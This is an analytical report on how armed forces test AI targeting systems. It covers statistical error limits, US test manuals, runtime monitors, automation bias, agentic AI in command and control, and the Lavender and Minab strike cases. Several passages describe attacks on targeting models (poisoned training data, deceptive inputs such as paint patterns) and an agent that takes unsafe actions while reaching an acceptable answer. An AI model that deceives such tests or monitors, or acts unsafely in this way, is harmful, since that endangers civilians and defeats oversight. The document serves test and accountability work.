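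Bayesian statistics lets testers count evidence from before the test. They start with a probability for each possible error rate and revise these probabilities as results come in. In a simple version, they count what they already know as 1,000 clean trials, so they need only 1,995 more to support a limit of one in a thousand. The smaller number is justified if the earlier evidence came from the same software in similar conditions. For the drone in the town, 1,000 clean trials in the desert might count as 50 or none, and no formula can determine the right number.

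The chance that a claimed error rate is wrong can also add more risk than the claimed rate itself. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, while the other 10 percent have one in a hundred. A passenger on a new model then faces an accident risk of about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the chance that the certification was wrong.

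Trials without a fatal mishap reduce this doubt, sometimes quickly. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that the drone causes one fatal mishap in a million missions, and think there is a 10 percent chance that it causes one in a hundred. The expected risk is about one in a thousand per mission. After 1,000 missions without a fatal mishap, it falls to about one in a million, because a drone with the higher rate would almost certainly have had one by then.

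This shortcut around the 3 million missions works only if the true mishap rate can't lie between the good case and the bad one. If the bad case is one mishap in 10,000 missions, the same 1,000 clean missions reduce the expected risk only from 11 in a million to 10 in a million. The engineers' guess about the bad case affects the answer much more than the test does, so an authority should ask to see the result for several guesses.

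Strigini recommends having a more modest backup claim in case the main one is wrong. For the drone, the backup claim might be that the interlock alone blocks 999 out of 1,000 wrongful attacks. Showing that takes about 3,000 suitable trials and doesn't depend on the classifier.

### Safety arguments and restricted use

Kapusta and colleagues, some of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, propose a structured safety argument, like the British safety case, for every military AI system. Its main claim would be that the system achieves its purpose without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope".

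The main benefit is that somebody has to write down the weak steps, where a reviewer can challenge them. The argument can also combine evidence that doesn't fit into one formula, such as trials of the classifier, an analysis of the interlock's circuits and attempts to fool both. But it doesn't produce an error rate that the evidence doesn't support. Good engineering practice makes faults less likely, but it doesn't show how often the remaining ones will cause a failure either. IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard's drafters accept that very high reliability is very difficult to show that way.

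Restricting where and when a force may use a system is often more effective, because it reduces the range of conditions the trials must represent. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several ways conditions can change. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different, as they do in snow. In a label shift, the mix of vehicles changes, for example when fewer of them are military. In a concept shift, the correct label changes although the input looks the same, as when an army borrows a civilian lorry.

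Restricting the drone to one stretch of desert, in summer and in daylight, prevents many covariate shifts, but no geographic limit will prevent a concept shift. A label shift changes the drone's precision but not its false-alarm rate, so the earlier trials remain useful.

The weapon can enforce some restrictions itself. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks whether the current input resembles the training data and, if it doesn't, hands control to a simpler and more dependable system. The drone's simpler system could hold fire. The Department of Defense notes that testers then have to show that the monitor works too. Showing that it misses fewer than 2 percent of unfamiliar scenes would take 149 different unfamiliar scenes, and the tests may omit the most dangerous scenes because nobody thought of them.

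Some checks avoid this difficulty because they don't rely on the image. Shaya suggests comparing the drone's known viewing angle with the nearest one in the training data for each type of vehicle, and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. Engineers can test such a rule like ordinary software. The rule addresses a rather large cause of error, but only that one.

### Data from service and the comparison with driverless cars

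Records from service are the only evidence certain to come from the conditions of use, including the enemy's real tactics. An authority can gradually justify more confidence in a system as it completes more missions without a surprise. But people are exposed to the system's errors while the force collects this evidence. If the true rate of fatal mishaps is one in a hundred missions, the force will probably learn this from a death.

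Even then, the force may not learn the error rate. After a strike behind enemy lines there may be nobody to check the wreck, and a vehicle the drone ignored leaves no record of a miss. The force could instead estimate performance from the software's own outputs, but *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that one family of such methods tends to overstate a radar detector's performance when conditions shift, which is when a commander most needs a warning. The paper proposes a better method, but a force would still have to check it against known cases.

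Low error rates are much easier to show for driverless cars, because their operators can gather hundreds of millions of miles on public roads before claiming that the cars are safer than human drivers. American drivers have very roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so by the same formula it would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show a lower rate. Non-fatal injury crashes are much more common, so showing a lower rate of those takes far fewer miles. Even car operators could not gather enough miles to support a much stricter claim. Strigini mentions a possible requirement of one death in ten billion miles, which would take 30 billion miles to show.

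The cars also gather their miles in the same conditions they will carry passengers in. Crashes usually come to light, and police and insurance records provide a human rate for comparison. Other drivers may be careless, but few are trying to make the car crash. As with weapons, one weakness is that operators update the software, so the miles come from a mixture of versions.

An armed force could copy part of this approach by flying unarmed drones over its own towns in peacetime and letting the software nominate targets. The force knows where its own military vehicles are, so any other vehicle the software nominates is very likely a false alarm, and nobody has to label the millions of vehicles the software correctly ignores. This could produce a well-supported false-alarm rate before the drone carried a weapon. However, the rate would apply to buses and lorries at home rather than in another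 country, and the flights would provide little evidence of how often the drone misses enemy vehicles whose crews are trying to hide.

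## How armed forces test AI systems

A trial count is useful only if the trials use the right vehicles and someone acts on a bad result. In the United States, testing work begins when a military service writes its requirements and continues after the system is in use. Testers can report a bad result at any point but can seldom stop a programme. That power belongs mostly to the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a programme may enter its next phase.

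### From requirement to fielding

The service that wants the invented drone first writes down what the drone must do. The wording limits what testers can find later, because a drone can't fail a requirement that nobody wrote. The officials who approve requirements can send back a vague one, and stopping a programme costs least at this point.

Developmental testing comes next. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report from the US Congress's audit office, describes it as how contractors and the government get feedback on a design before initial production or deployment. For the drone, engineers would run its software on stored pictures, fly the drone over a test range, and count false alarms and misses. If the counts are too high, the programme manager can delay the next step, and the milestone decision authority can refuse to let the programme move on. The Pentagon's research and engineering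 office approves the developmental test strategy for some of the largest programmes, but only advises on the others it oversees.

Developmental testers also look for hazards that an error count would miss. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes a team preparing to fly an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the project had completed the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, the team used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for commands that would be dangerous if given too early, too late, for too long or not at all. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. The issues included unclear handovers between the person and the software, which more accurate software would not have fixed.

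In operational testing, typical users work with the system in realistic conditions. Ordinary soldiers would operate the drone, and testers would count the wrongful attacks by crew and software together. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees each service's own operational test agency and by law must approve the operational test plan for a major programme. The programme can't go beyond low-rate production until the test is complete and the director has reported on it to the defense secretary and Congress. The report doesn't have to be favourable. The director can hold up a programme because its test was inadequate, but other officials decide what to do if an adequate test reveals a high error rate.

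Live-fire testing measures how well a system survives attack and how much damage its own weapon does. Another law bars full production of major weapons until these tests are finished, although the defense secretary can waive the tests if they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers both operational and live-fire testing of AI, also requires testers to consider attacks on the software, in which an enemy could corrupt the training data, deceive the software with misleading inputs or extract information from it. For the drone, testers would look for paint patterns that make a troop carrier appear civilian.

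The milestone decision authority then decides whether to field the system, and most autonomous weapons also need the second senior review under Directive 3000.09. The manual requires programmes to monitor a system in service and to set criteria in advance for retesting it. It also requires testers to support safeguards such as automatic alerts and a way to restore an earlier software version.

The legal bars on full production apply to major programmes. A cheap drone bought in small batches may avoid them, even though its software could make as many mistakes per vehicle as an expensive drone's. The manual, by contrast, covers AI systems bought through any of the department's acquisition pathways, including the fast ones.

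### Four sets of data

The manual divides the data for an AI model into four sets:

- The training set teaches the model. It can contain real data, synthetic data or both, and nobody may use it to judge operational performance.
- The validation set comes from the same population as the training set. Developers use it to check how well the model is learning and to adjust settings that control the learning.
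- The test set shows what the model can and can't do once learning is complete. Developers and testers share it so that they evaluate the model in the same way.
- The independent test set has no items in common with the others, and testers do not share it with the developers. It must represent operational conditions and include both familiar and unfamiliar examples, with room for faulty inputs.

Testers withhold the independent set because developers could otherwise fit the model to it, even unintentionally. Suppose the drone's supplier has 20 versions of the software, each with a true false-alarm rate of 2 percent. Each version has about a 5 percent chance of classifying 149 civilian vehicles without an error. If the supplier tries all 20 on those vehicles, and their errors are independent, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. The supplier could then submit that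 version in good faith, although it is no better than the others.

Testers can also leak information about the independent test set, because the supplier learns a little about its contents each time they report a result and the supplier sends back a new version. The manual allows the set to grow over time, which would help, but it doesn't require this or limit how often testers may reuse the same items.

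Training and test sets with "no items in common" can also still be very similar. Two photographs of the same lorry taken a second apart are different items, so a test set could satisfy the rule even if every lorry in it also appears in the training data. The manual suggests two checks that would reveal this. Testers can measure how different the test data are from the training data, and how closely the test data match the place where the system will be used. For the drone, it would be simpler to require that no vehicle, street or day of filming appears in both sets.

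The programme manager and the test organisations set up a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test data. This is practical because testers seldom have enough pictures of their own. But the programme manager also wants the system to pass, so the testers should have the final say over what goes into the independent test set.

Testers also need to see how the supplier built the model. The manual requires programme managers to give them access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, but a supplier may regard both as trade secrets. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems warns that in some cases the government can't query a model separately from the system around it. It suggests asking companies to bid with different levels of data sharing, so that officials can compare the price of access with the cost of the extra testing they would need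 without it. Access also lets testers check whether the model reaches correct answers for good reasons. If the drone recognises troop carriers partly by the sand around them, it won't perform as well in a town as it did in the desert.

### What testers measure, and how much they test

The manual lists accuracy, precision, recall and robustness against hostile inputs as measures for the model. Recall is the share of real targets that the model detects, or 100 percent minus the miss rate. Programmes must also explain how they will choose further measures to suit the mission.

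The three measures named in the manual do not include the false-alarm rate, which is a weakness for targeting software. Precision also reflects false alarms, but it changes with the base rate, so a programme could report all three measures honestly and still mislead a commander about what to expect. Testers should also report the false-alarm rate, and calculate precision using the base rate in the area where the unit will fight.

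The manual also requires testers to evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and the people who use it. They must examine how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it does things nobody intended and how fast it responds. They must also check whether users can predict its actions and recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. The methods can include physiological measurements of the operators.

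The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems adapts the test to the operator's role. If an operator approves each action, testers should focus on whether the display supports an informed decision. If an operator only supervises, testers should check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the operator, and whether the operator then responds effectively. If nobody supervises, testers must show that the system stays within its orders on its own. The same drone software might therefore need three different tests. The department's AI guidebook adds that a person monitoring a system must remain effective when overworked, tired or bored. A one-hour demonstration with alert operators would not show that.

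Testers decide how much testing a system needs by assessing what could go wrong in the mission and how serious it would be. But the manual has no table or formula that converts a level of risk into a number of trials. It also allows programmes to use data from the training phase to help decide the scope of later tests. If the supplier's early results make the system look better than it is, the independent test could be too small to reveal the problem.

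### Writing a requirement that a system can fail

The two guidebooks, both from 2025, are most useful on how to write requirements. The Department of Defense uses "detects targets as well as humans", which would be a natural requirement for the drone, as an example of one that is hard to test. "Humans" could mean the best person or the average one, and "as well as" could refer to average performance, performance on a good day, or how seldom the drone does very badly. People vary a lot at such tasks, and machines can react sharply to small changes in their surroundings, so two honest testers could disagree on whether the drone meets the requirement.

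Seven months later, the Department of Defense recommended human performance standards as a baseline in its guidebook on autonomous systems. It acknowledged that suitable standards may not exist for every task, and it was still developing tools to apply them. Measuring human performance first and then writing the result into the requirement as a number can reconcile the two guidebooks. If trained crews mislabel 4 percent of civilian vehicles in the desert, the requirement should be "no more than 4 percent" in those conditions, with no mention of humans.

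Requirements for autonomous behaviour can also contradict each other or leave gaps. One example in the guidebook is a robot arm that must not touch any object but must also pick up a tool. Engineers might fix this by listing the objects the arm must avoid, but no list can include everything that might enter the room. The drone would have the same problem if its only protection for civilians were a list of places it may not attack.

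The guidebook advises writers to state what a system must do rather than how, specify which decisions it makes, set measurable goals, record the assumed operating conditions and ask only for the minimum capability needed. A requirement for the drone that followed this advice might be:

*In daylight and clear weather, over towns in the named region, with a crew that has completed standard training, the system shall nominate fewer than 2 percent of civilian vehicles and fewer than 0.5 percent of buses and ambulances, and shall miss fewer than 10 percent of military vehicles. Each vehicle counts once. Testers shall demonstrate each figure with 95 percent confidence.*

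Anyone can work out from this text what the test will involve. Showing that the software meets the second figure, for example, requires testing it on 598 different buses and ambulances without an error. The drone's present software, which has a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, would almost certainly fail, and the supplier would know this before bidding.

Advice from the Department of Defense could undermine such a requirement. The department expects fuller testing to let AI programmes miss a minimum in one area if they exceed the requirement in another and the mission still succeeds. With a lower decision threshold, the drone would find 2 more of the town's 50 military vehicles and raise 57 more false alarms. A programme office might call that a good trade, since the people in those 57 vehicles have no say in defining the mission. The requirement should therefore state that the false-alarm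 limit can't be traded for better performance elsewhere.

### Who supplies the pass mark

The manual sets no numerical pass mark, and the guidebooks don't appear to either. The manual leaves that number to the people who write each programme's requirements. A team of testers and programme staff helps choose the measures. If the requirements contain no error limit, testers can report that the drone wrongly nominated 2 percent of civilian vehicles as targets, but they have no basis for failing it.

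The Department of Defense comes closest to asking for an error limit when it advises programmes to document their risk tolerance and specify acceptable ranges of behaviour before deployment. This is good advice, but programmes are not required to follow it.

The same guidebook favours task-based certification, in which a system qualifies for one task at a time, as a new pilot does. The drone could qualify first to nominate vehicles in open desert by day, then at night, and only later in towns. This suits recognition software because each certificate would cover the conditions that testers had tried. However, the guidebook also calls for certification standards to evolve with the technology. Unless someone outside the programme must approve each change, a standard could evolve to fit whatever the latest version can do.

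Some requirements may never have a numerical measure. The Department of Defense writes that the rule on human judgment in Directive 3000.09 must become "a testable hypothesis", but concedes that measures for its ethical principles are not well established.

### How programmes follow the advice

GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using detailed digital models of the product, and getting regular feedback from users. The policies for buying software and for urgent needs included some of these practices, but those for the two pathways that account for most weapons spending largely did not. GAO also reviewed documents from eight weapons programmes and found no evidence that any of the programmes had used the practices.

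The auditors left guidance out of their comparison because programmes are generally free to ignore it. The two guidebooks are guidance, so a programme manager could skip all their advice on requirements without breaking a rule.

According to GAO, programmes often blame testing for delays when the tests have only revealed that the plans were too optimistic. The average major programme expects to take about 12 years to deliver its first capability, and a fault found near the end is expensive to fix. Officials at one Air Force test centre said that testers traditionally didn't share their findings until someone had signed the final report. If the drone's testers worked that way, its supplier might retrain the model several times before hearing that it confuses buses with troop carriers. Testers also depend on programmes to pay for new testing tools, which gives a programme some control over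 how well it can be tested.

GAO's findings show that good practice on paper is weak evidence that a programme follows it. GAO focused mainly on how to deliver weapons faster and did not measure error rates, so the findings don't show that the Pentagon fields inaccurate systems. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In November 2025, while the report was awaiting publication, the defense secretary ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements.

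### Language models and the gap in the rules

The manual focuses on supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, as the drone's classifier does. It does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. The Department of Defense intends to extend it once test procedures for the other types mature. The AI guidebook leaves emerging issues in testing generative AI to future releases, and the guidebook on autonomous systems excludes decision aids that don't physically act. A language model that drafts strike options for a commander therefore falls largely outside all three documents.

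In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory, without a person directing each step. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing", but it is hard to know what that would involve. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined 240 test practices from 26 documents, with a focus on American, British and NATO practice. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

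### How an agent's errors accumulate

Each step an agent takes becomes an input to the next. If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete only 67 percent of 20-step plans without a mistake. To complete 98 percent of those plans without a mistake, it could get at most about one step in a thousand wrong.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. An agent that misreads the position of a bridge at step two may base the next 18 steps on that error, or it may notice the conflict at step five and correct it. Testing the steps separately can't show which will happen. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to judge the whole path, including which tools the agent used and in what order, because an agent can take an unsafe action and still reach an acceptable final answer.

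Groups of agents add other kinds of error. A mistake can seem more authoritative each time another agent repeats it. Agents can also produce plans that are sound separately but don't fit together. In one scenario in the paper, three agents plan supply, strikes and intelligence collection on different timetables. A tester who checked each plan alone would miss the conflict.

Language models can help with grading because they can read thousands of recorded paths. But Richard and colleagues cite research in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. They consider such graders suitable for exploring and sorting results but not for certifying a system.

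### What coverage would mean

Testers of ordinary software divide inputs into classes and try a few from each. This works badly for agents because similar-looking actions can have very different consequences. The paper describes an agent that proposes two changes. One moves a maintenance unit, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack starts. Both changes reassign a unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and try only the harmless one.

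Testers cannot try every sequence of actions an AI agent might take. An agent that can use any of 10 tools at each of 10 steps has 10 billion possible sequences, before counting the different instructions it could give each tool. Richard and colleagues suggest adapting a practice from makers of driverless cars, who declare the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for. Testers of a military agent would similarly declare its role and conditions, then measure what share of that declared space their tests cover.

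Suppose that the declared space for the reassignment agent has five types of unit, four phases of battle, three states of communications, and an enemy that is or isn't using deception. That makes 120 combinations, so 30 runs of each would take 3,600 runs, which is manageable in simulation. Testers could then claim full coverage, but 30 runs without a failure would still leave room for a failure rate of up to 9.5 percent in any one combination. They would also know nothing about conditions they hadn't declared. An enemy will try to create those conditions, and an opponent's tactics are much harder to list in advance than roads and weather.

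The paper therefore combines coverage with rules that a separate program enforces while the agent runs. For example, a rule might block any order that moves the screening unit without a commander's approval. Engineers can check such a rule far more thoroughly than they can check the agent, as with the drone's interlock.

The notes an agent keeps through a month of operations may make it behave differently from the version that testers approved, even though nobody has changed the software and so nothing has triggered a new test. One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, give it some of the same inputs as the agent in service, and compare their behaviour. Test results could also carry an expiry date.

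These proposals rest mainly on reasoning from how agents work. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments, and they note that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. They leave the authority that fields the system to decide how much error is acceptable, so an agent can have thorough coverage and still lack an error limit.

### British and NATO practice

Richard and colleagues cite the Ministry of Defence's 2026 definition of testing and evaluation, which includes assuring that systems are safe and fit for purpose. In Britain, test results also serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Richard and colleagues consider the link between such evidence and the claim it supports the weakest part of the case for fielding an agent. The US Department of Defense now recommends similar arguments for autonomous systems. Both a British safety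 case and an American test plan need an error limit, and JSP 936, the British defence rulebook on AI, leaves defence organisations to set their own.

NATO offers less to compare because its members test and approve their own weapons. Its revised AI strategy of July 2024 called for a shared approach to testing across the alliance, using a network of test centres. Common test methods would let one ally interpret another's results, but they wouldn't require both to accept the same error rate.

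The difference could matter when allied systems work together. In one scenario in the August 2026 paper, a national system with its own rules of engagement and chain of approval joins a coalition's network of agents. The network then differs from the one testers approved. If that system passes on vehicle nominations from software with an 8 percent false-alarm rate, an ally that accepts no more than 2 percent may unknowingly act on them. Each nomination would need to carry a record of which system made it and the error rate measured for that system in testing, so that the receiving force could apply its own limit.

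## How much operator review reduces error

A person usually checks a target nomination before anyone fires, and many approvals depend on that check. Directive 3000.09 exempts most operator-approved weapons from senior review, and Admiral Cooper cited human approval as the safeguard during the Iran campaign. But people who check a machine also make mistakes that testers can count.

### A reviewer's two error rates

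In the town, the hypothetical drone nominates an average of 66.5 vehicles, 47.5 military and 19 civilian. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong nominations the reviewer rejects. A catch rate of 80 percent leaves an average of 3.8 civilian vehicles approved for attack, while a catch rate of 20 percent leaves 15.2.

Reviewers also reject some real targets. Suppose a careful reviewer wrongly rejects 10 percent of the correct nominations and a hasty one 2 percent:

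| Reviewer | Catch rate | Correct nominations rejected | Civilian vehicles attacked | Military vehicles attacked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 19 | 47.5 | 71% |
| Hasty | 20% | 2% | 15.2 | 46.6 | 75% |
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 3.8 | 42.8 | 92% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 9.5 | 23.8 | 71% |

An operator who decided each nomination by coin toss would, on average, halve the number of civilian vehicles attacked. The catch rate alone would make this review seem useful, but precision wouldn't change, because the operator would reject military and civilian vehicles at the same rate. Testers therefore need to measure both catch rate and precision.

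The careful reviewer cuts the share of civilian vehicles attacked from 2 percent to 0.4 percent, but raises the share of military vehicles that escape from 5 percent to 14.5 percent. Under the cost rule, the unreviewed drone was worth using in the town only if a wrongful attack was less than 2.5 times as bad as a missed target. The hasty reviewer raises that limit to about 3, and the careful one raises it to about 11. Even with the careful reviewer, the drone is not worth using in the town for anyone who thinks a wrongful attack is 19 times as bad as a missed target.

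Combining review with a higher decision threshold reduces error more than review alone. At the higher threshold, the drone nominates 40 military vehicles and 1.9 civilian ones. If the careful reviewer's rates stayed the same, about 36 military vehicles and 0.4 civilian ones would remain. But the reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of the civilian vehicles, because those that still score highly are the ones that look most like military vehicles, to people as well as to software. If the reviewer caught 40 percent of these harder cases, about 1.1 civilian vehicles would remain, and the drone would be worth using for any ratio up to about 32.

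Adding a second reviewer helps less when both reviewers make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent and each caught 80 percent, 0.76 civilian vehicles would be left. But if three of the 3.8 that the first reviewer approved look military to anyone who sees the same picture, the second reviewer will approve those three too. The second can catch only some of the remaining 0.8, so more than three vehicles will get through.

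### When the calculation fails

A catch rate measured on a test range holds in the field only if the reviewer can see what is wrong. Suppose that 10 of the 19 wrong nominations come from a database that still lists a bus depot as a barracks, and the reviewer checks nominations against the same database. The reviewer will approve all 10. If the reviewer catches 80 percent of the other nine, an average of 11.8 civilian vehicles will still be approved, so the real catch rate is 38 percent. A current photograph or a phone call to someone who knows the town might expose the database error, but more careful review won't.

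How much review reduces error also depends on how much time the reviewer has. If the drone takes ten hours to examine the 1,000 vehicles, its reviewer gets a nomination about every nine minutes. If the unit assigns ten drones to the same reviewer, a nomination arrives every 54 seconds. Larwood and colleagues say that people who don't have time to understand a recommendation may stop using the system or may follow the recommendation anyway. Only the first response is likely to lead to complaints.

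Reviewers can also learn to trust the machine, and better software makes this more likely. At the original threshold, more than one nomination in four is wrong, so a reviewer gets regular practice in rejecting nominations. At the higher threshold, about one in 22 is wrong, or two in a ten-hour shift. In a simulated targeting task with 18 participants, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found that bad advice from decision aids reduced accuracy more when the aids were usually reliable.

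### Experiments on automation bias

Michael Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 directive, and Lauren Kahn ran what is probably the largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the AI also affected the results.

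That finding is useful for deciding whom to train, but it doesn't show how often operators would catch the drone's errors. The participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

Holbrook and colleagues tested a task closer to a targeting decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In a simulated drone mission, participants judged whether images showed enemies or civilians, and then a robot agreed or disagreed with them. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants reversed their judgment in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

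Public experiments in which soldiers check current targeting software are hard to find. The best numbers come from medicine, where the participants are professionals doing their own job. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the very experienced ones were correct 46 percent of the time and the inexperienced ones 20 percent. These figures don't carry over directly to the drone, but if they were its reviewers' catch rates, between 10 and 15 of the 19 civilian vehicles would get through. That makes the hasty reviewer in the table seem more plausible.

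A 2025 study of 28 pathology experts, by Rosbach and colleagues, found a smaller effect. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, then saw the AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct first answer in 7 percent of cases, though the AI improved performance overall. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors worse. Many targeting systems don't require reviewers to make their own estimate first, as these experts did.

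The effort required to reject an AI suggestion also affects how many errors reviewers catch. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,784 people on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Sceptics of AI caught more errors, and paying for accuracy had no consistent effect. A targeting cell that requires a written justification for each rejection, but only a click for each approval, is likely to get more approvals.

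Review can make results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. For the drone, a reviewer who is worse than the software at recognising troop carriers from the same picture might reject many real targets and catch few of the buses that the software mistakes for troop carriers.

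### Training, explanations and confidence scores

Training can increase operators' trust in a machine as easily as it can improve their judgment. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

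General teaching about AI doesn't remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases, with advice from a language model, to 44 physicians who had all completed a course on using AI. The group whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the other group. The course wasn't enough to prevent this gap, though the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it. Practice on the system's own typical mistakes seems more promising. The drone's reviewers could study 100 examples of buses that the software had labelled as troop carriers.

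Evidence on whether explanations help reviewers is mixed. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations or from displaying the AI's confidence across their experiments. An explanation is most useful if it gives the reviewer something to check, such as the date of the photograph or the source of the claim that a building is a barracks.

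A confidence score can help when it reflects current conditions. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 pilots fly simulated approaches in which ice might form on the aircraft. Those who could see changes in the system's confidence had fewer stalls and were more willing to reverse a wrong response. But the drone's score of 0.95, based on the test range, can mean an even chance of being right in the town, and a reviewer who sees that score will probably not treat the nomination as that uncertain.

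When operators see the AI's advice may matter more than how it is displayed. Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when participants saw it before forming their own judgment. A drone operator could likewise classify a vehicle before seeing the software's label. This takes longer, so it is more practical for a parked lorry than for an incoming missile.

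The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's model recommends with a confidence of 0.94. It proposes several procedures for units to try. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, confidence score, model and data source, and the commander acknowledges each before approving. Another requires a second person to authorise riskier strikes. People could easily follow these procedures without thinking at three in the morning. The best proposal is for the legal officer to ask whether the unit can tell that the target is lawful from evidence that doesn't come from the AI, because without such evidence the reviewer has no basis for correcting it.

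### Lavender: a disputed error rate

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israel had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the army approved wide use of the list after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 percent of them correct. They said officers then spent around 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that he was a man.

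According to The Cove, the army acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The army said that its systems aid human analysis rather than replace it, that analysts had to examine targets independently, and that the published figures were "baseless in fact". So Lavender's existence is established, but its error rate, the length of the list and the time spent on each review are not.

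If Abraham's figures are correct, the review could hardly have worked. He reported that at its peak the system had marked 37,000 people. If 10 percent were wrong, 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake. Checking whether a target is male catches an error only when the system has marked a woman, so it catches no misidentified men. At 20 seconds per name, ten officers could have reviewed all 37,000 in about 21 hours each.

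An army needs a clear review procedure whether the error rate was 10 percent or 1 percent, and whether the list had 37,000 names or 3,700. The Cove argues from this that the figures make little difference, but they matter for setting an error limit, because the higher figures imply 3,700 people wrongly listed and the lower ones imply 37. An army that disputes the published rate could support its case by publishing the correct one, along with the share of nominations that its analysts rejected.

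Even if accurate, the 10 percent figure measures only the share of men on the list who did not belong to an armed group. It does not account for whether a man was a lawful target when the bomb fell, or who was with him.

### The school in Minab

*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives a death toll of at least 157 at the Minab school, including 120 schoolchildren, while other reports give more than 170. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its perimeter. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, a wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

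The United States has not published its findings. KEYT reported that Central Command received an independent investigation in April, but an official said the military needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers. In late June President Trump told reporters, "I don't think it was us", according to the Associated Press (2026). IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) described a plan to hold the report until after the November elections, and no public version appears to have come out by early December. Most of what is known about the targeting therefore comes from unnamed officials.

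Their accounts largely agree about the data. Central Command used coordinates based on outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst recorded changes at the site years before the strike, but the note went unseen and the military's systems didn't share information. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, similarly says that analysts saw the walls, separate entrances and playground, but nobody put them into the main targeting database.

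The role of AI is more contested. According to Chennamkulath, officials familiar with the inquiry listed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI among the failures. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. But sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude, the language model then used with Maven, did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest. These accounts could all be true if Maven recommended the school because people had failed to update its record, and a person then approved the recommendation. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

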